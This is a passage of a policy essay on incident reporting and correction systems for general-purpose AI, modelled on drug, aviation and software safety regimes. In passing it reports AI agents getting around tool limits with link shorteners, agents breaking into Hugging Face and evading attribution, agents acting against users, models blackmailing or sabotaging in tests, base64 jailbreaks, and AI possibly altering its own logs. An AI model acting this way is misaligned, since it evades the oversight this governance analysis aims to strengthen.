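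A developer can change its system prompt with little work, but Ezell and colleagues note that the prompt may not apply when another company connects its own software to the model. OpenAI could therefore correct ChatGPT overnight and leave a homework app built on the same model unchanged. A prompt change can also cause harm just as quickly. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

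Filters check text going into or out of a model. They let a developer block a dangerous answer without retraining the model, but people can find wording that gets through. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which AI systems refused harmful requests in plain English but complied with the same requests in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A filter can also miss requests encoded this way.

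Retraining is the only one of the four that can remove the fault from the model itself, and Kutasov and colleagues tested how well it does so. They used fictional situations that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different examples, with these results (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
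|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude resists and explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests, and the model trained on them did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on test-like situations reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits.

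A developer that retrains a model on the exact cases people have reported may learn less from its own tests afterwards. The score improves, but the same fault may still appear in situations nobody has tested. Kutasov and colleagues saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

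The results for the advice examples are encouraging, but most of the experiments used older and smaller models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer that has stopped its chatbot from praising bad business plans can't assume the chatbot will also stop agreeing with a user's delusions.

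AI may make retraining much faster. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude searched for ways to correct ten kinds of fault, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*). On average, Claude's best methods for reducing deception closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Six experienced researchers, who couldn't test and revise their ideas as Claude could, averaged 20%. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on larger models.

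Claude Sonnet 5 then tried more than 50 ways to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But all these faults already had good tests, which Claude could use to check each attempt. When users report a new kind of harm, someone first has to build a test for it, and that may become the slowest step. The experiments also didn't test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training.

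### Models that nobody can recall

All four repairs work only if the developer still controls the model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can release a better version, but it can't delete the old copies or make people replace them. GM could trace the owners of its cars and offer them a new switch, but the developer may not know who has a downloaded model, because people can copy it, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on under another name.

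Companies that host downloadable models for others can switch their customers to a corrected version, and a regulator could order them to do so. That would reach many ordinary users but not someone who deliberately keeps an old copy. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that downloadable models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A recall notice would not stop someone from using a model this way.

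The developer of a downloadable model also can't see most of the harm it causes, because conversations with the model don't pass through the developer's servers. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should therefore cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build and run products. But permanent copies are useful for research, because an investigator can study the exact version involved in an incident years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from everyone.

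### Logs and privacy

A chatbot's log can include every word of a conversation and the time of each message, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect has to rely on medical notes and the patient's memory. Logs can also reveal near misses that nobody reported. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes small violations, including agents using link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems, so other developers can learn what kinds of behaviour to look for but may not be able to reproduce it.

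A log of a chatbot conversation doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards. Someone may stop writing because they feel better, have gone to bed or are in hospital. To find out whether a chatbot makes people ill, researchers would have to link conversations to medical records, as the FDA's Sentinel system links prescriptions to later illnesses. Many people would object, since they tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their doctor.

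Privacy also limits how long companies keep logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. It still had the evidence because it had kept its test logs, but an ordinary customer's log might have been gone by then. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps nothing by default.

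Automatic monitoring can make up for part of this loss. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that checks business customers' use for signs of misuse without retaining their data. This protects secrets, but a monitor finds only what its designers thought to look for. If a new kind of harm comes to light a month later, nobody can search the old conversations for it.

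Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a short period, and for longer when someone needs to investigate or when agents do riskier work such as making purchases. This seems a sensible compromise, though it is better suited to detecting sudden harms than slow ones. A log kept for 30 days may show an agent emptying a bank account but not a user gradually replacing all their friendships with a chatbot.

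### Rerunning a failure

An investigator who has a log and the same version of the model can repeat a failure and change one thing at a time. In the pharmacy case, they could remove the system prompt, correct the child's weight or repair the dose calculator, and see which change eliminates the wrong dose. A doctor can sometimes stop a drug and start it again, but can't repeat the experiment many times on identical patients.

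Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a failure may not recur in a single rerun. If a model fails in 2% of attempts, an investigator needs about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The arithmetic is the same as in the rule of three for drug trials. Recording the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, can help reproduce the original answer, but a rerun may still differ if a web page has changed or the chatbot's memory of the user is gone. If an agent broke into a real website the first time, the investigator has to build a copy of the site, and the model may recognise the copy as a test.

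Outsiders also need the developer's permission to run a version that is no longer on sale. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access, either at the developer's offices or through a special connection. If an incident were serious enough, investigators would get closer access to the model's workings.

### Updating everyone at once

The developer of a hosted model can correct it on its own servers. Users don't have to install anything, so a hospital can't leave the faulty version running for a month, as it might with a scanner that needs a patch. The exceptions are businesses that stay on an older version because a new one might break their software.

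A bad update spreads as quickly as a correction, as it did with GPT-4o. Correcting the model for everyone at once also leaves no users on the old version for comparison. If complaints then fall, the reason might be the correction, a school holiday or the end of a run of news stories. A developer could instead give the new version to a randomly chosen tenth of users first and compare them with the rest. This would provide better evidence, but the other users would keep the faulty version for longer, which would be hard to justify if the fault were dangerous.

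### Reading millions of records

AI can read a large share of a billion conversations, far more than people could. When Anthropic looked for break-ins like those in its security tests, it first scanned about 141,000 records of its models at work and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, so the prospect of an independent review helped correct the company's own search.

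Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would need about 80 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four known cases again is a weak test of the method. A search that catches half of all such incidents would catch all four about 6% of the time. The first stage also looked only for signs of internet access, so it could not have found a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions. And a developer that uses its own model to look for that model's faults may miss the ones the model is bad at detecting. People can check a random sample of the records the AI marked as harmless, but for ordinary conversations this means strangers read private messages from users who did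 nothing wrong.

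## What would an equivalent system for general-purpose AI require?

Software that can read millions of records helps only the company that holds the records. A system like those for drugs, aircraft and software would also take reports of harm from outsiders, compare the harms with how much people use the model, investigate the worst cases, order corrections and warn other developers. Each of these parts exists in at least one of the four older systems. Proposals for AI mostly include the same parts but differ on how much developers should have to report and who should investigate.

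### The main proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents, while a legal duty misses harms outside its definitions. Gailmard and colleagues propose starting with a narrow duty to report severe harm and widening it as the receiving agency gains experience. After the Hugging Face breach, GovAI proposed extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

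Matias and Zhang are more concerned with who has to report. New York's law covers the largest developers, defined partly by how much computing power they use for training. But a small model can do a lot of damage if it acts as an agent with access to tools, so Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a model's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the breach, published a proposal in July 2026 on what outside investigators need to see.

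| Proposal | What companies would report | Who would investigate | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Incidents defined in a national framework | A new independent agency | Reports from the public |
| Gailmard and colleagues | At first, only severe harms | Existing agencies, with help from universities | Use of existing systems such as the FDA's |
| GovAI | Harms and near misses, including in training | Independent investigators, for serious cases | Checks that developers carry out repairs |
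| METR | A systematic record of agents' misbehaviour | Independent researchers, who lead or review the work | Terms of access |
| Matias and Zhang | Incidents anywhere in the supply chain | Left open until standards exist | Agents and downloadable models |

Serious misbehaviour by AI agents seems rare enough for GovAI's wider reporting duty to work, although Gailmard and colleagues worry that a broad duty would overwhelm an agency with poor reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that a METR review covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The true number is probably higher.

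### Taking in reports

Wei and Heim identify seven choices in the design of a reporting system but don't recommend one set of options. Learning and accountability need opposite rules, so this table lists the seven choices for two separate channels, one for each purpose.

| Choice | Channel for serious incidents | Channel for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| What is the aim? | Accountability | Learning |
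| Who reports to whom? | Companies report to a regulator | Anyone reports to a body that can't punish |
| Which kinds of incident? | Safety, security and rights | Safety, security and rights |
| How close to harm? | Actual harm and agents' escapes | Near misses and flaws too |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Who knows the reporter's identity? | The regulator | Only the staff who take in the report |
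| What happens next? | Investigation and orders | Warnings and statistics |

The second channel would borrow from drug safety monitoring, which accepts reports from patients, and from NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots. The main difference with AI is that users often don't know whose model an app uses. They also tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. So the app should have a report button that records the model version automatically, attaches the conversation if the user agrees, and sends a copy to the shared body.

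That body would then pass each report to people who understand the subject. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI failures in medical devices to the FDA and those in aviation to NASA. Dixon and Frase want every agency to collect the same basic details, because American states adapted a common list of hospital errors differently, which made their data hard to combine. Cybersecurity reporting is also fragmented, with at least 45 separate requirements across 22 US federal agencies, according to Wei and Heim. A simpler model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of anything from chemical spills to rail accidents and forwards them to the right agency.

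Opening the channel to everyone would bring in many useless reports, and some people might file false ones to damage a competitor. But staff wouldn't have to investigate every report. EMA narrows a huge number of drug reports to a few dozen signals a year for its safety committee. A reporting system for AI could similarly group reports by model version and type of failure. Staff could give more weight to reports that include a conversation the developer can match to its logs. A large volume of reports would still be a problem if each one carried a legal deadline, which is a good reason to keep the two channels separate.

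In the United States, the standards agency NIST could run the open channel because it has technical staff and no power to fine developers. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. But NIST would need more money, as its AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. In the EU, the channel would need to be separate from the AI Office, which can impose fines. Shaffer Shane has proposed that Britain's technology department build its own capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

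Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily. Trade unions help to run some of the airlines' programmes, but AI developers have almost none, and they compete fiercely. Few railway companies joined when NASA copied its aviation system for railways, and AI developers might stay away too. But a reporting channel for AI could accept reports from a developer's staff even if the developer had not joined.

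### Counting use and keeping records

Reports can't show how large a risk is without exposure data. Gailmard and colleagues point out that an agency would need to know how often people use a model and how often they ask it a given type of question. The agency could get these numbers without collecting private conversations in one place if it followed the model of the FDA's Sentinel system. It would send every developer the same program, and each developer would run it on its own logs and return only totals, such as the number of conversations about combining medicines.

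Sentinel's partners can count prescriptions from billing codes, whereas AI developers have to decide what each conversation is about. If each developer used its own classifier, differences between the classifiers could look like differences between the models. If they all ran the same program, their counts would be easier to compare but would still miss most use of downloadable models. Developers have little reason to publish unflattering totals, so the law would probably have to require them to.

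Investigators also need an equivalent of the flight recorder. Dixon and Frase suggest saving a snapshot of the model and its surroundings at the time of an incident. Because companies delete many conversations after a month or so, a serious report should immediately require the developer to keep the relevant logs and the exact model version. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve.

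An AI agent with enough access might alter its own logs, which an aircraft can't do to its flight recorder. The voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October therefore call for tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer notes. That month, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and argued that companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.

The victim of a break-in may also need to know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face detected its attackers before OpenAI recognised them as its own agents. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution, and one way to provide it would be an identifier like an aircraft's registration number. The developer's network would have to attach it, since an agent evading controls might leave it out.

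### Investigating the worst cases

Dixon and Frase proposed an independent agency for AI investigations in 2024, citing the NTSB's work on transport accidents. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI revived the idea after the Hugging Face breach. They argue, in comments covered by Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. Once an incident met a clearly defined trigger, their proposed agency could demand documents and testimony about that incident only. The law would protect certain confidential information.

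Congress is considering a similar system. A bipartisan bill proposed in November would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but it couldn't compel companies to hand over evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would need the power to compel evidence and members who are harder to dismiss.

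An engineer can learn a lot from a broken part on a table, but an AI investigator usually has to run the model. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour
- read complete records of what the agents did
- interview the developer's staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

METR also suggests removing part of the training data in the deepest investigations to see how the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR would allow investigators to do a narrower one first and publish basic facts, much like the preliminary report after an air crash. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach had far less access and couldn't run the main model involved.

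METR has the skills for this work and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it lacks the legal power to demand evidence. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted the researchers' access to information, but a company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter. A public agency could demand the evidence and hire METR or a similar group to analyse it. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for recording conflicts of interest, which would matter here because the same few groups also test models at developers' invitation.

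### Ordering a repair

If the investigator is separate from the regulator, as in aviation, the regulator may ignore good advice. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB reviewed the FAA's responses to 33 recommendations after the Washington collision and found 11 unacceptable. US law gives the Transportation Department 90 days to respond to a recommendation, but it can't guarantee a good response.

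An equivalent system for general-purpose AI would need someone with the power to order a developer to act. In the EU, the Commission can now require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, a proposed Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Representative Lieu's office. Another bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

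The power to shut down a model would be useful if the model were out of control, but it is poorly suited to most faults. Shutting down a model because it gave bad advice about one medicine would deprive hundreds of millions of people who use it for other things. A regulator should also be able to order a warning on one subject, a return to an earlier version, or retraining by a deadline. As with an airworthiness directive, the order should bind every company that runs the faulty version. Health and transport regulators could judge the urgency of faults in their fields, and a single AI regulator could issue the orders.

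### Checking that the repair works

A developer that tests its own correction may test only for the cases it already knows about. In October 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Similarly, an FAA advisory board of outside experts reviewed Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX. GovAI would require developers to plan how they will correct failures, and someone would then check that they had carried out the plan.

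Tests before release would miss some faults in the correction, as they do with any new product, so someone should also check it in use. Utah is testing checks that become less strict as use grows. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

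The pilot sensibly loosens its checks based on the number of patients rather than the number of months. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes among them would still be compatible with a rate of 1 in 167. Weekly samples would also take a long time to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a mistake in 1 prescription out of 1,000 and a doctor checked 50 a week, the chance of finding a mistake each week would be about 5%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for stronger drugs.

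Because doctors can't approve every chatbot answer before a user sees it, a developer of general-purpose AI could release an update to a small share of users, have experts read a large sample of answers on risky subjects, and then expand the release in stages. The count of reviewed answers should restart after each major update, because good results from one version are weak evidence about the next.

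### Warning other developers without forming a cartel

A harmful tendency doesn't fit a CVE entry, so a notice about an AI model would have to describe the behaviour, which questions produce it and how often, and what probably caused it. It should include a test that other developers can run on their own models.

Developers could share some of these notices under an existing agreement. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. But Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and that it is unclear how companies use it. The agreement probably wouldn't cover bad medical advice or encouragement of delusions.

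Companies may also worry that closer cooperation would break competition law. On 4 September 2026, three state lawmakers urged the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

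A warning about a fault helps competitors improve their products, whereas an agreement to slow down could leave customers with fewer or worse ones. The lawsuit therefore need not stop developers from sharing warnings, though a cautious lawyer might conclude from it that they should tell competitors nothing. The risk grows when companies discuss what they will do next. For example, if two developers agreed to stop answering medical questions, their customers could reasonably complain.

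Developers could avoid most of this risk by reporting to a neutral body, which would remove business plans from the reports and send the lesson to everyone at once, including small developers outside the industry group. Official guidance would also help. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about AI in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance of this kind.

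### Protecting reporters and the people they hurt

Companies that fear lawsuits may write vague reports, so Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour for those that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. GovAI would first test safe harbours in a pilot. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protection from legal liability that arises from taking part. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

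Bereaved families could fairly object that a broad safe harbour protects the company they blame. The law could answer much of this objection by protecting only the report, not the underlying evidence, as it does with the NTSB's conclusions. A jury wouldn't see the developer's analysis, but the family's lawyers could still demand the chat logs and question engineers under oath.

However, injured people might not know which records to ask for. The Meltons' lawyer found the changed ignition switch only because an expert took two switches apart, and a family can't examine an AI model that has been withdrawn. Developers should therefore also have to keep the evidence and, where they can identify injured people, tell them that an incident may have affected them.

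A more radical model is the US system for vaccine injuries. Since the 1980s, US law has limited lawsuits against vaccine makers, and a fund financed by a tax on vaccines pays people for recognised injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. But the fund relies on a list of known injuries and how soon each one appears after a dose. Nobody could yet write such a list for chatbots, and full immunity from lawsuits would weaken a developer's financial reason to prevent harm.

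Pilots report to NASA even though an injured person can still sue them, which suggests that people will report without full immunity. It therefore seems better to start with strong protection for individual employees, users and researchers, and lower fines for companies that report early, than with immunity from damages. But the evidence comes mostly from individuals, so a trial would be needed to see whether companies respond the same way.

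Publishing reports creates a similar conflict. Companies may admit less if every report names them, but outsiders can't check whether anyone acted on a report that stays secret. Removing names, as NASA does, would protect an employee or one of the thousands of companies that use a model. It would protect the few leading developers less, because readers could often guess which one was involved. A reasonable compromise would be to publish serious incidents under the developer's name once a correction is in place, and near misses only as totals and general lessons. If the developer missed the deadline for a correction, the regulator could publish anyway, as Project Zero does with software flaws.

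### An invented case: two medicines

Suppose a developer updates its main model on 1 March 2027. Doctors normally tell patients to stop taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, until they finish a course of the antibiotic clarithromycin. The antibiotic stops the body from breaking down simvastatin properly, and the build-up can destroy muscle. The old version of the model wrongly advised users that they could take both drugs in 0.1% of conversations about them, and the new version does so in 5%.

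People have 20,000 of these conversations a week, in the developer's chatbot and in apps built on the model. The number of wrong answers therefore rises from 20 a week to 1,000. On 8 March, a man in Ohio who followed the advice goes into hospital with muscle damage.

| Date in 2027 | With all the parts in place | With the arrangements of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | His pharmacist reports the chatbot's answer to the shared body | She can tell the developer, or report a drug reaction to the FDA |
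| 12 March | Two more reports name the same drugs and model version, and the developer has to keep its logs | Three companies may hold one report each, and logs may disappear after 30 days |
| 15 March | The developer counts 40,000 relevant conversations since the update; pharmacists read 1,000 and find 50 wrong answers | The developer could do this, but nobody can make it |
| 16–17 March | The developer adds a warning and then restores the old version; a regulator orders apps still using the new one to switch | The developer could act as quickly if it knew, but US regulators have no clear power to order the switch |
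| 19 March | The shared body sends other developers a description and test questions | Nobody has to tell them |
| 16 April | Independent investigators find that the update rewarded short answers, which often left out warnings | Outside investigators in the US need the developer's permission |
| 30 April | Outside testers ask a retrained version 3,000 new questions about the two drugs and get no wrong answers | The developer tests its own correction |
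| 3–24 May | A tenth of users get the retrained version; pharmacists read 6,000 conversations and find five wrong answers | The developer decides whether to check |
| 28 May | Other developers get the full findings and the final test | Nobody has to tell them |

The sample on 15 March puts the true rate of wrong answers between about 4% and 6.5%, so chance can't explain the rise from 0.1%. About 2,000 people have already received the wrong advice. The 3,000 correct answers on 30 April suggest the retrained version's rate is below 0.1%, and the five mistakes in May put it at about 0.08% in real use. The first warning comes eight days after the man's injury, and the checked correction takes 77 days.

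Existing arrangements would probably fail at the start. If the pharmacist told the FDA, its staff would most likely treat the case as a known reaction to simvastatin. The drug's label already warns of muscle damage, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to report the case within 15 days. One injury is also far below the American state laws' threshold for a catastrophic risk. In Europe, the developer might have to report serious harm to the man's health to the AI Office, but only if it accepted that its model had contributed. The model would give another 1,000 wrong answers during each week of delay.

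The March notice also helps people who have never used the faulty model. One competitor tries the test questions on its own model and finds that it gives the wrong advice 2% of the time. Nobody had complained about that model, so without the notice the competitor might not have looked for the problem until one of its users was in hospital.
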